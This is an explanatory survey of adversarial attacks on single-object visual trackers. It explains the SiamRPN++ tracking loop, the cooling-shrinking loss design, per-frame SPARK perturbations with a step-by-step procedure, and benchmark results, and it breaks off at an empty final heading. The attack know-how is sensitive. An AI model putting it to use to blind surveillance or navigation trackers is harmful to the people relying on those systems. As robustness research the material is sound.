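# Adversarial attacks on Siamese and transformer single-object visual trackers

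## How a single-object tracker works and what an attacker can change

Single-object tracking means following one object through a video. A person or another program marks the object with a box in the first frame, and the tracker must place a box around the same object in every later frame without further help. The target can be anything, including a kind of object that was not in the training data for the tracker's network. *A Deep Dive into Generic Object Tracking* (Aghaee Meibodi, Alijani and Najjaran, 2025) lists autonomous transport, video surveillance, medical diagnostics and robot navigation among the uses. They sort modern trackers into discriminative trackers, which train a small classifier while the video runs, Siamese trackers, which compare the target's first appearance with each new frame, and transformer trackers, which rely on the attention mechanism.

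An adversarial attack on a tracker is a small change to the pixels, computed to make the tracker produce errors. Researchers first found such changes for image classifiers, which process each image independently. A tracker, however, uses the box it predicts in one frame to choose which part of the next frame to search, so a small error in one frame can lead to another in the next.

### The tracking loop

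The loop that most attacks exploit goes back to SiamFC, the tracker that Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016) presented in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*. A Siamese network runs two images through the same feature extractor φ and compares the results. One image is the template $z$, a crop of the target from the first frame. The other is the search region $x$, a larger crop of the current frame. SiamFC slides the template's features over those of the search region and records how well they match at each position, an operation known as cross-correlation:

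$$f(z,x) = \varphi(z) * \varphi(x) + b$$

SiamFC finds only a position this way, and tries several image scales to follow changes in size. *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2018) introduced SiamRPN, which adds a component from object detection that scores candidate boxes and corrects their shape. Its successor, *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018), runs the same scheme on a much deeper network, ResNet-50, and became a standard test case in attack papers. This section uses the sizes in SiamRPN++ as its example.

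The tracker begins by cutting out the template. For a target box of width $w$ and height $h$ it takes a square with side

$$s = \sqrt{(w+p)(h+p)}, \qquad p = \frac{w+h}{2}$$

and resizes it to 127 by 127 pixels. For a square target the crop is twice as wide as the target, so the margin holds a good deal of background. SiamRPN++ extracts the template's features once and keeps them for the whole video.

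In each later frame, the tracker crops a square centred on the last predicted box. It recalculates $s$ from that box's size, makes the crop 255/127 times as wide as $s$, and resizes it to 255 by 255 pixels. If the last box was right, a square target appears about 64 pixels wide in both the template and the search region.

Li and colleagues' modified ResNet-50 produces one feature cell for every 8 pixels, a spacing called the stride. The search region yields a grid of 31 by 31 cells. The tracker keeps only the central 7 by 7 cells of the template, which fit into the search grid at 25 positions in each direction, so the output map is 25 by 25. SiamRPN++ correlates each feature channel separately and combines results from three depths of the network.

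Each of the 625 positions has five candidate boxes, called anchors, with different aspect ratios, which makes 3,125 in all. The score map gives each candidate a probability of containing the target. The regression map gives it four corrections, two for the centre and two for the size. The predicted width is $w_a e^{r_w}$, where $w_a$ is the anchor's width and $r_w$ is the width correction, and the height is computed the same way. Lowering $r_w$ by 0.69 therefore halves the predicted width.

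SiamRPN++ does not simply pick the highest score. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmtrack.models.track_heads.siamese_rpn_head*, an open-source version of the tracker, the program multiplies each score by a penalty for abrupt changes of size or aspect ratio, and then blends in a bell-shaped window that peaks at the centre of the search region:

$$\text{final} = (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{penalty}\cdot\text{score} + \lambda\cdot\text{window}$$

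The second term is the window penalty, which is based on the assumption that targets move little between frames. Debian's *siamrpnpp.py*, a one-file version packaged with the computer-vision library OpenCV, sets λ to 0.44. With that value, a false candidate 4 cells from the centre along one axis must outscore a central candidate by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 to win. At the edge of the map it needs a lead of about 0.79, so long jumps are harder for an attacker to cause but still possible.

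The tracker updates its box from the winning candidate. It adopts the candidate's centre outright but moves the size only part of the way from the old value to the new one, by at most 40 per cent in Debian's version and by less when the score is low. The updated box then sets the centre and scale of the next search region.

### How a small shift becomes a lost target

Drift is the growing distance between the predicted box and the real target over successive frames. Suppose the target stands still and an attack makes a candidate 4 cells off centre win in every frame, always in the same direction. With a stride of 8, four cells span 32 pixels of the resized search region, about half the width of a square target. Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, used this 4-cell distance to train their attack on SiamRPN++.

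Each attacked frame moves the centre of the tracker's next crop another 32 pixels away from the target, so after four frames the gap is 128 pixels. The search region extends 127.5 pixels from its centre to its edge, so in the fifth crop the target's centre lies just outside and only half of the target is visible at the border. A fifth step widens the gap to 160 pixels and removes the target altogether, and from then on no candidate in the search region is correct. The attack succeeds within five frames, a fifth of a second of ordinary video, without a large jump between frames.

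The arithmetic leaves out several factors. The target itself moves, sometimes in the same direction as the box and sometimes away from it. The tracker still responds to the true target while it is visible, and the perturbation must keep working on a crop whose content changes each time. If the predicted box shrinks, the next crop covers less of the scene and the target leaves it sooner. A lost target can also come back into view. *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows a case in which the tracker recaptured its target only because the target happened to return to its earlier place. Long-term trackers are designed to recover lost targets. Those that Nakka and Salzmann attacked switch to a search region of 850 by 850 pixels when their confidence falls below 0.8. An attack on such a tracker must both suppress the true target and make a false one look convincing.

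### Attention in place of correlation

Transformer trackers keep the template and the search region but compare them in another way. The network represents each crop as a set of vectors, or tokens, each standing for a small patch. From every token it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It matches each query against the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values accordingly:

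$$\text{attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. When the queries come from the search region and the keys from the template, each patch of the search region takes up information about the parts of the target that resemble it.

*Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) describes the differences between four such trackers that recur in the attack literature. TransT (2021) stays close to the Siamese design. Two convolutional streams extract the features, attention fuses them, and separate heads produce classification scores and box corrections. The tracker then picks the candidate with the highest score, so an attack written for SiamRPN's scored candidates needs little change to work on TransT.

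MixFormer (2022) extracts and compares features in the same layers. Its search tokens attend to both the template and the search region. In its "asymmetric" version, which needs less computation, the template tokens attend only to one another, so noise in the search region cannot reach them. Noise in the template still reaches the search tokens at every mixing stage. OSTrack (2022) lets information flow in both directions. ROMTrack (2023) keeps two copies of the template, one that attends only to itself and one that mixes with the search region. It passes features of the mixed copy to the next frame so that the tracker can follow changes in the target's shape.

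Tracker outputs have also changed. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues point out that newer transformer trackers predict the final box directly and do not return a list of labelled candidates, so attacks whose objective depends on that list cannot be used on them. However, the same study describes ROMTrack's output stage as a centre-based localisation head, and heads of that type compute an internal map of likely target centres. An attacker with full access could target that map, but would have to write a new objective for it.

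Trackers have continued to use templates and search regions through several changes of network. *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes both in Siamese, transformer and autoregressive trackers, the last of which condition each prediction on earlier ones. Accuracy on LaSOT, a benchmark of long videos, has risen from 49.6 per cent for SiamRPN++ in 2018 to 76.7 per cent for the larger of Chen and colleagues' models. *SMTrack* (2026), which extracts features with a state-space model instead of attention, reaches 71.9 per cent.

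Trackers based on the SAM family of segmentation models now lead the field. SAM 3, a general segmentation model, outlines the target with a mask, and its tracker compares each frame with a small memory bank of past frames. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 per cent of the trackers entered in the VOTS2026 challenge derived from the SAM family, and that its own extension of SAM 3 sets the best result on 10 of 12 benchmarks. Because these models encode the whole frame, not a crop around the last box, the drift calculation above does not apply to them. Attack results on SiamRPN++ are also little guide to how vulnerable these models are until someone tests the attacks on them.

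### What the attacker controls

Yan and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, which change the pixel values that enter the network, from physical ones, such as printed posters or patterned eyeglasses. The attacks covered here are digital and assume that the attacker can alter the image after the camera records it and before the tracker reads it, through a compromised camera, a hijacked video stream or the tracking software itself. These experiments do not show that a person in front of the camera could achieve the same effect.

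Many of the attacks also assume that the attacker can alter the search region after it has been cropped and resized, which is where Yan and colleagues and Nakka and Salzmann add their noise. In practice, the attacker would need the tracker's last box to know where it will search next, and would have to either interfere inside the program or map the noise back onto the pixels of the full frame. Video compression could weaken the noise before it reaches the tracker.

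Under that common assumption, the attacks differ in which images they change. A template attack changes only the template or the first frame, after which the attacker needs no further access to the video. Other attacks change every search region, either with new noise each time or with a perturbation computed once per video and reused. In the literature, "one-shot" can mean either a template attack or a reused perturbation. The attacker computes a universal perturbation in advance and applies it to any video and any target.

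Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the victim's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each output would change with each input pixel. In a black-box attack, they work without those gradients. They can query the tracker with altered frames and observe the boxes it returns, or reuse noise computed on another tracker, which is called a transfer attack. Some methods fall between the two categories, such as a noise generator that needs the victim's gradients during training but then produces perturbations in a single pass without them.

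An untargeted attack succeeds when the tracker follows anything other than the target. A targeted attack succeeds only when the predicted box follows a path set by the attacker. This condition is much stricter, because the attack fails if the tracker loses the target but wanders at random.

Finally, the attacker sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. For a perturbation δ, the constraint is $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Nakka and Salzmann use budgets of 8 and 16, about 3 and 6 per cent of that range.

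### The gradient-sign step

Most white-box attacks build on one calculation. Let $L(x)$ be a loss that is small when the tracker is right, for instance the negative logarithm of the score it gives to the true target. The attacker wants to raise $L$ within the budget. For small changes the loss behaves almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

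Each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ takes its full permitted size and the same sign as the derivative. That gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The loss then rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A search region of 255 by 255 pixels with three colour channels has 195,075 values. Changing each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss can have a large total effect, even when the changes are too faint to notice.

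The linear approximation fails over longer distances, so stronger attacks take several smaller steps and compute the gradient anew after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. This procedure is the Basic Iterative Method (BIM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure, but it usually starts from a random point within the ε budget. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the tracker, which makes it hard to keep up with video at 30 frames a second.

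Whether an attacker adds or subtracts the gradient's sign depends on how the loss is written. If it is written for the wrong box that the attacker wants the tracker to choose, the attacker subtracts to lower the loss. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues note that of two well-known per-frame attacks, RTAA adds the gradient's sign and SPARK subtracts it.

### Measuring the damage

Attack papers use the metrics that benchmarks already used to compare trackers. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true centre. It ignores the size of the box, and the fixed threshold is stricter for large targets than for small ones. An error of 20 pixels is trivial for a bus that fills the frame but misses a pedestrian filmed from a drone completely.

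Overlap, which accounts for size, is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for a miss to 1 for a perfect match. Success is the share of frames whose overlap exceeds a threshold. Papers usually average success over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and report the result as the area under the success curve (AUC). AUC is almost the same as average overlap, the mean overlap across frames, which the GOT-10k benchmark reports. GOT-10k also excludes the object classes in its test videos from its training set, as *SUMO* (2026) explains, so a tracker cannot benefit from having trained on the same classes.

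| Benchmark | Test videos | Usual measures | SiamRPN++ without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 100 | success, precision | 0.696, 0.914 |
| UAV123 | 123 | success, precision | 0.613 (success) |
| LaSOT | 280 | success, normalised precision | 0.496 (success) |
| TrackingNet | 511 | success, precision | 0.733, 0.694 |
| GOT-10k | 180 | average overlap | – |
| VOT2018 | 60 | EAO, accuracy, robustness | 0.414, 0.600, 0.234 |

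The scores come from Li and colleagues, except the OTB100 precision, which comes from Yan and colleagues. Robustness counts failures, so lower is better.

A drop in accuracy means little without a statement of how much the image changed. The budget ε limits only the largest change to any pixel value. The mean absolute perturbation averages the change over all pixel values, so noise concentrated on the target can have a large maximum and a small mean. Yan and colleagues used this mean to compare their attack with ordinary noise. Their attack on the search regions cut the success of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 from 0.696 to 0.349. The heavier of their two Gaussian noise settings cut it to 0.389, but that noise was plainly visible and their attack's was not.

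VOT2018 restarts the tracker after each failure. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmtrack.models.sot.siamrpn*, the program records a failure when the overlap falls to zero, skips ahead five frames and restarts the tracker from the true box with a new template. Accuracy is the average overlap in the frames where the tracker is still on the target, which excludes failed and skipped frames.

An attack that throws the box off the target therefore adds a failure and removes the worst frames from the average. In the drift example, the overlap for a square target is about one third after the first attacked frame and zero after the second. The benchmark then puts the box back on the target. VOT2018 also excludes the ten frames after each restart from the accuracy score, because a tracker that has just received the true box would score misleadingly well. An attack that throws the box off again within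 those ten frames adds another failure but does not change accuracy. Restarts raise the average overlap even without an attack. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.600 for SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 with restarts and an average overlap of 0.498 without them.

Nakka and Salzmann's results with a budget of 8 show this more clearly. Their attack raised the number of restarts on VOT2018 from 69 to 1,524, but accuracy fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. On OTB100, which never restarts the tracker, the same kind of attack on the same tracker cut success from 69 to 14.9 per cent. Accuracy can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In the VOT2018 comparison, Yan and colleagues' attack on the search regions lowered accuracy further, to 0.49, with only 423 restarts. Their attack also shrinks the predicted box, which reduces the overlap while the tracker is still on its target.

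On VOT2018, the expected average overlap (EAO) is the better figure to read. It estimates a tracker's mean overlap on a video of typical length without restarts, counting every frame after a failure as zero. Nakka and Salzmann's attack lowered it from 0.340 to 0.017. Their clean score is well below the 0.414 that Li and colleagues published for SiamRPN++, so a drop in EAO is meaningful only relative to the clean score from the same paper. Later VOT challenges no longer restart the tracker after a failure. They start it at several fixed points in each video and let it run, and Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues use this protocol on VOT2022.

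## Lowering the target's score and shrinking its box

SiamRPN++ produces a score and a set of corrections for every candidate box, and an attacker can corrupt either. The cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) of Yan and colleagues corrupts both. Its cooling part lowers the scores of the candidates that cover the target, so the hot spot on the score map fades. Its shrinking part makes the predicted box too small. A trained network produces the adversarial noise, so the attacker needs the tracker's gradients only during training.

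### The two losses

The attacker first runs the tracker on clean images and marks every candidate whose target probability exceeds a threshold. These candidates normally lie on or near the target. The attacker then runs the tracker on the altered images and computes both losses only on the marked candidates.

SiamRPN++ gives each candidate two raw scores, $f^+$ for target and $f^-$ for background. The probability of "target" depends only on the gap between them:

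$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f^+-f^-)}}$$

The cooling loss averages this gap over the $N$ marked candidates, with a margin $m_c$ as a floor:

$$L_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\max\big(f_j^+ - f_j^-,\; m_c\big)$$

The shrinking loss treats the width and height corrections in the same way:

$$L_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\Big[\max\big(r_j^w,\; m_w\big) + \max\big(r_j^h,\; m_h\big)\Big]$$

Yan and colleagues set all three margins to −5. Once a candidate falls below −5, it contributes a constant and no gradient, so only the rest affect training. Without this floor, training could keep lowering the total by pushing a few candidates further down.

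A gap of zero means a target probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of −5 means $1/(1+e^5)$, or about 0.7 per cent. The attack has to aim this low because the tracker picks the best candidate even if its probability is below 50 per cent. A target at 30 per cent is still chosen if every other candidate is at 1 per cent. A size correction of −5 multiplies an anchor's width by $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, which reduces a 64-pixel anchor to less than half a pixel.

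The margin of −5 makes sense only for raw scores. Nakka and Salzmann, who reuse both losses in their own attack, write the cooling loss with probabilities, as $p-(1-p)$. This difference never falls below −1, so a floor of −5 would have no effect. They may have simplified the notation, but anyone who implements their formula will get a different loss from the original.

A third term, the L2 loss, penalises the squared difference between the altered image and the clean one. The generator minimises

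$$L = 0.1\,L_C + 1\cdot L_S + 500\,L_2$$

The three terms have different units, so a larger weight does not mean that a term is more important. The last term penalizes noise but, unlike a budget ε, sets no hard limit on the change to any pixel. Raising its weight makes the noise fainter but limits how far the other two terms can be reduced.

### How the box shrinks over several frames

The tracker does not adopt a predicted size outright. In OpenMMLab's version of SiamRPN++, the new width is a blend of the old width and the predicted one:

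$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,w_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \eta = 0.38 \cdot \text{penalty} \cdot \text{score}$$

The value 0.38 comes from the settings in OpenMMLab's *An example of SiameseRPN++*. If the box keeps its shape, the penalty is $e^{-0.05(r-1)}$, where $r$ is the factor by which the predicted size differs from the previous size.

Suppose the winning candidate has a score of 0.9 and the attack halves its predicted width and height. The penalty is then 0.95 and η is 0.33, so the box loses about 16 per cent of its width in that frame. If the attack does this in every frame, the box is half its original width after four.

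Stronger shrinking does not always reduce the tracked box faster. With these settings, the tracked box shrinks most when the predicted box is a fifth of the old size, and even with a perfect score the tracked width falls by only 25 per cent in one frame. At a correction of −5, the penalty falls to about 0.0006 and the tracked box hardly changes. The value of −5 is therefore a stopping point for training, but would be a poor goal for the attacker in an actual frame.

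The formula also makes the two losses conflict, because the blend depends on the winning candidate's score. If cooling lowers that score to 0.1, halving the box takes 38 frames instead of four. At a score of 0.007, it takes about 570 frames, or 19 seconds of video. If cooling worked perfectly, the box would barely change size. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, using both losses does much more damage than cooling alone, which suggests that the winning candidate usually keeps a substantial score under attack.

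Shrinking the box also shrinks the next search region, which is about four times as wide as the box when the box is square. If the target is 100 pixels wide and the box is correct, the region extends 201 pixels from its centre. If the box is half that width, the region extends only 100 pixels, and a moving target leaves it in half the time.

The target also looks larger in the smaller crop. After resizing, it is about 127 pixels wide, compared with 64 in the template. OpenMMLab's training settings rescale search images by at most 18 per cent, so the tracker was not trained on targets at twice the expected size. OpenMMLab's code keeps each side of the box at 10 pixels or more. Shrinking by 16 per cent per frame, the 100-pixel box reaches this minimum in about 13 frames. The crop is then 40 pixels wide and, if it is still centred on the target, lies entirely inside it, so the tracker has to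 match a template of the whole object against a magnified piece of its surface.

### Training the generator

The noise comes from a U-Net, an image-to-image network that shrinks its input to a coarse representation in several steps and then restores the full resolution. Yan and colleagues train it for two input sizes. They pad the 127-pixel template crop to 128 pixels and trim it afterwards, and they enlarge the 255-pixel search crop to 512 pixels and shrink the result back. They chose 512 as a compromise because long-term trackers switch between crops of 255 and 831 pixels.

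The training videos come from GOT-10k, which has more than 10,000 sequences and over 500 object classes. This variety is meant to make the noise work on objects outside the training set. Yan and colleagues sample every tenth frame. Each training step uses one template and up to 15 search regions from the same video, a limit set by their graphics card's memory.

Each search region in the training data is cropped around the true box of the preceding frame, to imitate a tracker that is working properly. The data therefore contain no crops from a tracker that has drifted or whose box has shrunk, but the attack has to work on such crops after its first successes.

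Many earlier generators of adversarial images were trained with a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic images. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking*, trained one alongside their generator, whose loss moves the peak of the score map. Yan and colleagues did not use a discriminator. They argue that the L2 loss already keeps the noise faint, and that two networks training against each other are hard to balance when the generator has other tasks to learn. Their results show that the attack works without a discriminator, but they did not train a version with one, so it is unknown whether it would have helped or hurt.

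On an RTX 2080 Ti, the generator takes less than 9 milliseconds for a search region and less than 3 for a template. Yan and colleagues call the attack imperceptible in time as well as in appearance. The claim about time is generous when every frame is attacked. Li and colleagues report that SiamRPN++ runs at 35 frames a second, or about 29 milliseconds per frame. If the generator and tracker ran one after the other on comparable hardware, an extra 9 milliseconds would lower that to about 27 frames a second.

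### Results on three benchmarks

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on SiamRPN++, the tracker whose gradients they had used to train the generator. They altered the template alone, the search regions alone, or both.

| Benchmark and measure | No attack | Template | Search regions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 success | 0.696 | 0.527 | 0.349 | 0.324 |
| OTB100 precision | 0.914 | 0.713 | 0.491 | 0.471 |
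| VOT2018 accuracy | 0.600 | 0.541 | 0.486 | 0.467 |
| VOT2018 robustness (lower is better) | 0.234 | 1.147 | 2.074 | 2.013 |
| VOT2018 EAO | 0.414 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| LaSOT success | 0.496 | 0.393 | 0.180 | 0.168 |
| LaSOT normalised precision | 0.569 | 0.448 | 0.219 | 0.201 |

Most of the attack's effect comes from noise in the search regions. Altering the template as well adds little, and on VOT2018 it doesn't increase the drop in EAO. The combined attack used the generator designed for search regions on the template too, so a generator designed for both might work better.

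The attack on the search regions halves the tracker's success on OTB100 and cuts it by nearly two thirds on LaSOT, whose videos are much longer. A shrinking or drifting box has more time to lose the target in a longer video, though the two benchmarks also differ in content. On LaSOT the attacked tracker's success falls to 0.180, well below the 0.336 of the older SiamFC. The template attack is no stronger on the longer videos, reducing success by 24 per cent on OTB100 and 21 per cent on LaSOT.

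The noise is faint on average because most of it is on the target and the rest of the crop is almost unchanged. In Yan and colleagues' example image, the mean change is 0.98 on the scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary noise changes the image far more but harms tracking less. The heavier Gaussian noise, which left a success of 0.389 on OTB100, has a mean change of 37.47. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, does the same damage with a mean change of 25.61.

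Nakka and Salzmann ran CSA again with a hard limit on how much each pixel could change. With a limit of 8, the tracker's success score on OTB100 was 0.348, almost exactly the original figure, so the attack does not depend on a few large changes. A limit of 16 made the attack slightly weaker, with a score of 0.371. Raising the limit apparently brings no benefit when the L2 loss already penalizes large changes.

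### What each loss contributes

To measure the effect of the shrinking loss, Yan and colleagues trained each generator with and without it.

| Altered images | OTB100 success, cooling only | OTB100 success, both losses | LaSOT success, cooling only | LaSOT success, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.527 | 0.578 | 0.393 | 0.441 |
| Search regions | 0.506 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.180 |
| Both | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.343 | 0.168 |

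When the noise is in the search regions, shrinking accounts for almost half of the total damage. Some of this damage is direct, because a box with half the correct width and height has an overlap of only 0.25 even if it is centred perfectly. But adding shrinking to cooling also lowers precision, which doesn't depend on the size of the box, from 0.690 to 0.491 on OTB100. The centre of the box must therefore be wrong more often too, which would make sense if a small box leads to a small search region and the tracker then loses the target.

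Adding the shrinking loss weakens the attack on the template. Yan and colleagues' main template results on OTB100 and LaSOT match those of the generator trained without it, so they measure the effect of cooling alone. They argue that a single altered template has to mislead the tracker for the whole video, which is already hard with one adversarial goal, and that a second goal makes it even harder to balance the attack against the L2 loss. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by trying other loss weights.

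They did not test shrinking alone either, but Nakka and Salzmann did, using one perturbation per video in every search region and a budget of 8. On OTB100, cooling alone reduced success to 58.8 per cent and precision to 66.5, while shrinking alone reduced them to 50.6 and 72.6. Shrinking therefore did more harm to the overlap, and cooling to the position of the centre. Combining them did more harm to both, reducing success to 38.7 and precision to 54.0.

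Nakka and Salzmann conclude that losses on the score are more effective than losses on the box. Their precision and EAO figures support this, but their success figures favour losses on the box. Another row in the same comparison lists a success of 65.4 per cent on OTB100, nearly the same as without an attack, alongside an EAO of 0.024 on VOT2018. That looks like a misprint, and small differences between the rows deserve little weight.

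### Where the box goes when the target's score drops

Cooling lowers the target's score but does not raise the score of any other location. When the target and background scores are close, the window penalty decides between them, and it favours the centre of the search region. *STA* (2019), an earlier attack that changes the target's texture, relies on this effect.

This helps the attacker only if the target has moved since the last frame, because the window penalty then holds the box near the centre. If the target has not moved, the box stays on it. With OpenMMLab's window weight of 0.42, a target one cell from the centre must score about 0.012 higher than a central candidate to be chosen. A target whose score has been lowered to 0.7 per cent, or 0.007, cannot do this even if the central candidate scores zero.

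The box then slowly falls behind the target. If a target 100 pixels wide moves 5 pixels per frame while the box stands still at its full size, the two stop overlapping after 20 frames, and the target's centre leaves the search region after about 40. With a stationary target, an attack that moves the box 4 cells per frame reaches the same two points after two and four frames. While the box is only lagging, the tracker can return to the target in any frame where the noise fails, as long as the target is still in the search region. If the target stops or turns back, the gap closes by itself.

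Even this may overstate the lag, because neither loss touches the two corrections for the centre of the box. OpenMMLab trains those corrections on candidates that overlap the true box by at least 0.6, which for squares of equal size allows an offset of a quarter of their width. The window penalty alone can therefore select a central candidate whose correction still points to the target. As long as the target moves less than a quarter of its width per frame, the box could keep following it, unless the noise also spoils the centre corrections. *Ad2Attack* (2022), a later attack on drone trackers, uses a loss that shifts the centre as well as the size, and it also raises the scores of the background.

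The measurements are consistent with this account. When the attack on the search regions used only the cooling loss, SiamRPN++ still placed its box within 20 pixels of the true centre in 69 per cent of frames on OTB100. Nakka and Salzmann supplemented the two losses with an objective that steers the tracker to a specific wrong location, and tracking success fell from 38.7 to 14.9 per cent.

Suppression has another drawback against long-term trackers, which widen their search when the score is low. Nakka and Salzmann tested a long-term version of SiamRPN++ on the long videos of VOT2018-LT, again with one reused perturbation and a budget of 8. Cooling and shrinking lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.61 to 0.53. The tracker also slowed from 16.3 to 9.0 frames a second, which they attribute to it repeatedly using the larger search region. Adding a convincing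 false location lowered F1 to 0.18 and slowed the tracker less, to 12.4 frames a second.

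## Computing a new perturbation for each frame

An attacker can use the tracker's gradients to optimise new noise for each frame while the video runs, rather than training a generator beforehand. The noise then fits the exact image and the tracker's current state, but every gradient step takes time.

*SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes the constraints on an attack that computes new noise for each frame. When a frame arrives, the tracker has already processed the earlier ones, so the attacker can no longer change them. The later frames do not exist yet, so the attacker cannot tune the noise over the whole video the way some attacks on action recognition can. The noise must also be ready before the next frame arrives. At 30 frames a second, the attack and the tracker together have 33 milliseconds to process each frame.

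### Attacking every frame or every tenth

Guo and colleagues first tried ordinary image attacks on a SiamRPN tracker with AlexNet, a small and fast feature network. They used FGSM, BIM and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which is based on optimisation. The attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to make the tracker follow a chosen false path. For each OTB100 video, this path moved at random by 1 to 10 pixels per frame, and a frame counted as a success if the predicted centre lay within 20 pixels of the path. In some runs they computed new noise for every frame. In others they computed it for only a tenth of the frames, either at fixed intervals or at random, and reused the latest noise in between.

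| Attack | New noise for | Success (%) | Mean absolute perturbation | Steps per frame | Time per frame (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | every frame | 8.0 | 1.24 | 1 | 56.2 |
| BIM | every frame | 69.6 | 5.88 | 10 | 326.0 |
| C&W | every frame | 57.7 | 1.31 | 10 | 264.0 |
| BIM | every tenth frame | 53.7 | 3.36 | 4.6 | 189.5 |
| C&W | every tenth frame | 23.5 | 1.27 | 4.6 | 121.4 |
| BIM | a random tenth | 17.8 | 5.96 | 0.95 | 39.1 |

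None of the attacks that computed new noise for every frame were fast enough for ordinary video. Even FGSM, which takes a single step, took 56 milliseconds per frame, and it almost always failed. BIM succeeded in most frames but took about ten times the interval between frames, and Guo and colleagues call its noise perceptible. C&W did nearly as well with less than a quarter of the distortion, so per-frame attacks don't necessarily need noise as strong as BIM's.

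BIM did much better with fixed intervals than with random ones, and Guo and colleagues infer from this that noise carries over to nearby frames to some extent. The age of the noise explains part of the gap. It averages 4.5 frames at fixed intervals and 9 frames with random choice, where about a third of frames have noise at least 10 frames old. The two runs also differ in computation. Ten steps on every tenth frame should average one step per frame, but the table lists 4.6 for the fixed-interval run. That run seems to have optimised nearly half of all frames, so its 53.7 per cent probably overstates how well old noise works.

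### SPARK: correcting the previous frame's noise

SPARK keeps the noise from the previous frame and adds a small correction:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \Delta_t$$

Here $E_t$ is the full perturbation for frame $t$ and $\Delta_t$ is the increment. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the previous perturbation is usually already close to a solution. In one example, the optimisation took about seven steps to converge at frame 41 and only two at each of the next eight frames.

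To compute the increment, the attacker runs the tracker on the clean frame and notes the box it chooses, $b_{\text{ref}}$. If $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of that box on the altered frame and $y_i$ the score of any other candidate there, the untargeted attack minimises

$$y_{\text{ref}} \;-\; \max_{\text{overlap}(b_i,\,b_{\text{ref}})=0} y_i \;+\; \mu\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{2,1}$$

The first two terms compare the score of the reference box with that of its rival, the highest-scoring candidate that does not overlap it at all. Their difference is negative when the rival scores higher. Minimising it lowers the target's score and raises the score of another location to which the box can move, whereas the cooling loss does not provide such a location. In the targeted version, the rival is the candidate at the attacker's chosen position.

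A small lead in score may not be enough, because SiamRPN trackers also apply the window penalty. If the target is square and centred, the nearest non-overlapping box of the same size is eight cells away. With the window weight of 0.44 in Debian's version of SiamRPN++, that box must outscore a central one by about 0.59 to be selected. The formula does not include this margin, so the attack has to push the difference well below zero.

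The last term discourages large increments. $\Gamma$ is a matrix that holds the new increment and the recent earlier ones. The L2,1 norm divides the entries of a matrix into groups and adds up the Euclidean lengths of the groups. Penalising this sum tends to drive whole groups to zero, while penalising a sum of squares only makes them small. The effect of the term depends on the grouping, which Guo and colleagues do not specify. If each increment forms a group, the earlier increments contribute only a constant, so only the size of the new one matters. If each pixel's increments across frames form a group, the penalty is weaker where earlier increments have already changed the image, which favours changing the same pixels again.

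With either grouping, the penalty is weak. Its weight μ is 0.00001, so it contributes at most that much to the gradient at any pixel value. SPARK uses only the sign of the gradient, and the penalty can reverse a sign only where the attack's own gradient is smaller than that. The penalty can still produce sparse increments. Each step moves a pixel value by 0.3, so two steps change it by 0.6 if their signs match and cancel out if they differ. Where the pixel hardly matters to the attack, the penalty makes the second step undo the first. Guo and colleagues observed that the increments became sparser from frame to frame, but they report no run without the penalty, so how much it contributed is unknown.

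For each frame after the first, the attacker does the following:

1. Crop the search region around the box that the attacked tracker predicted in the previous frame.
2. If the frame number is a multiple of 30, discard all stored increments and allow ten steps. Otherwise keep them and allow two.
3. Take these steps down the gradient of the objective and clip the result.
4. Store the new increment, and add the sum of all stored increments to the search region.
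5. Run the tracker on the altered region and save its box for the next crop.

This schedule averages 2.27 steps per frame, close to the 2.25 that Guo and colleagues measured. They chose to restart every 30 frames because videos usually have 30 frames a second. The restart also stops the noise from building up. Two steps in each of the 29 frames after a restart could change a pixel value by 17.4, but the measured mean change is about 1, which suggests that most of the increments cancel out or vanish.

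### How well SPARK works

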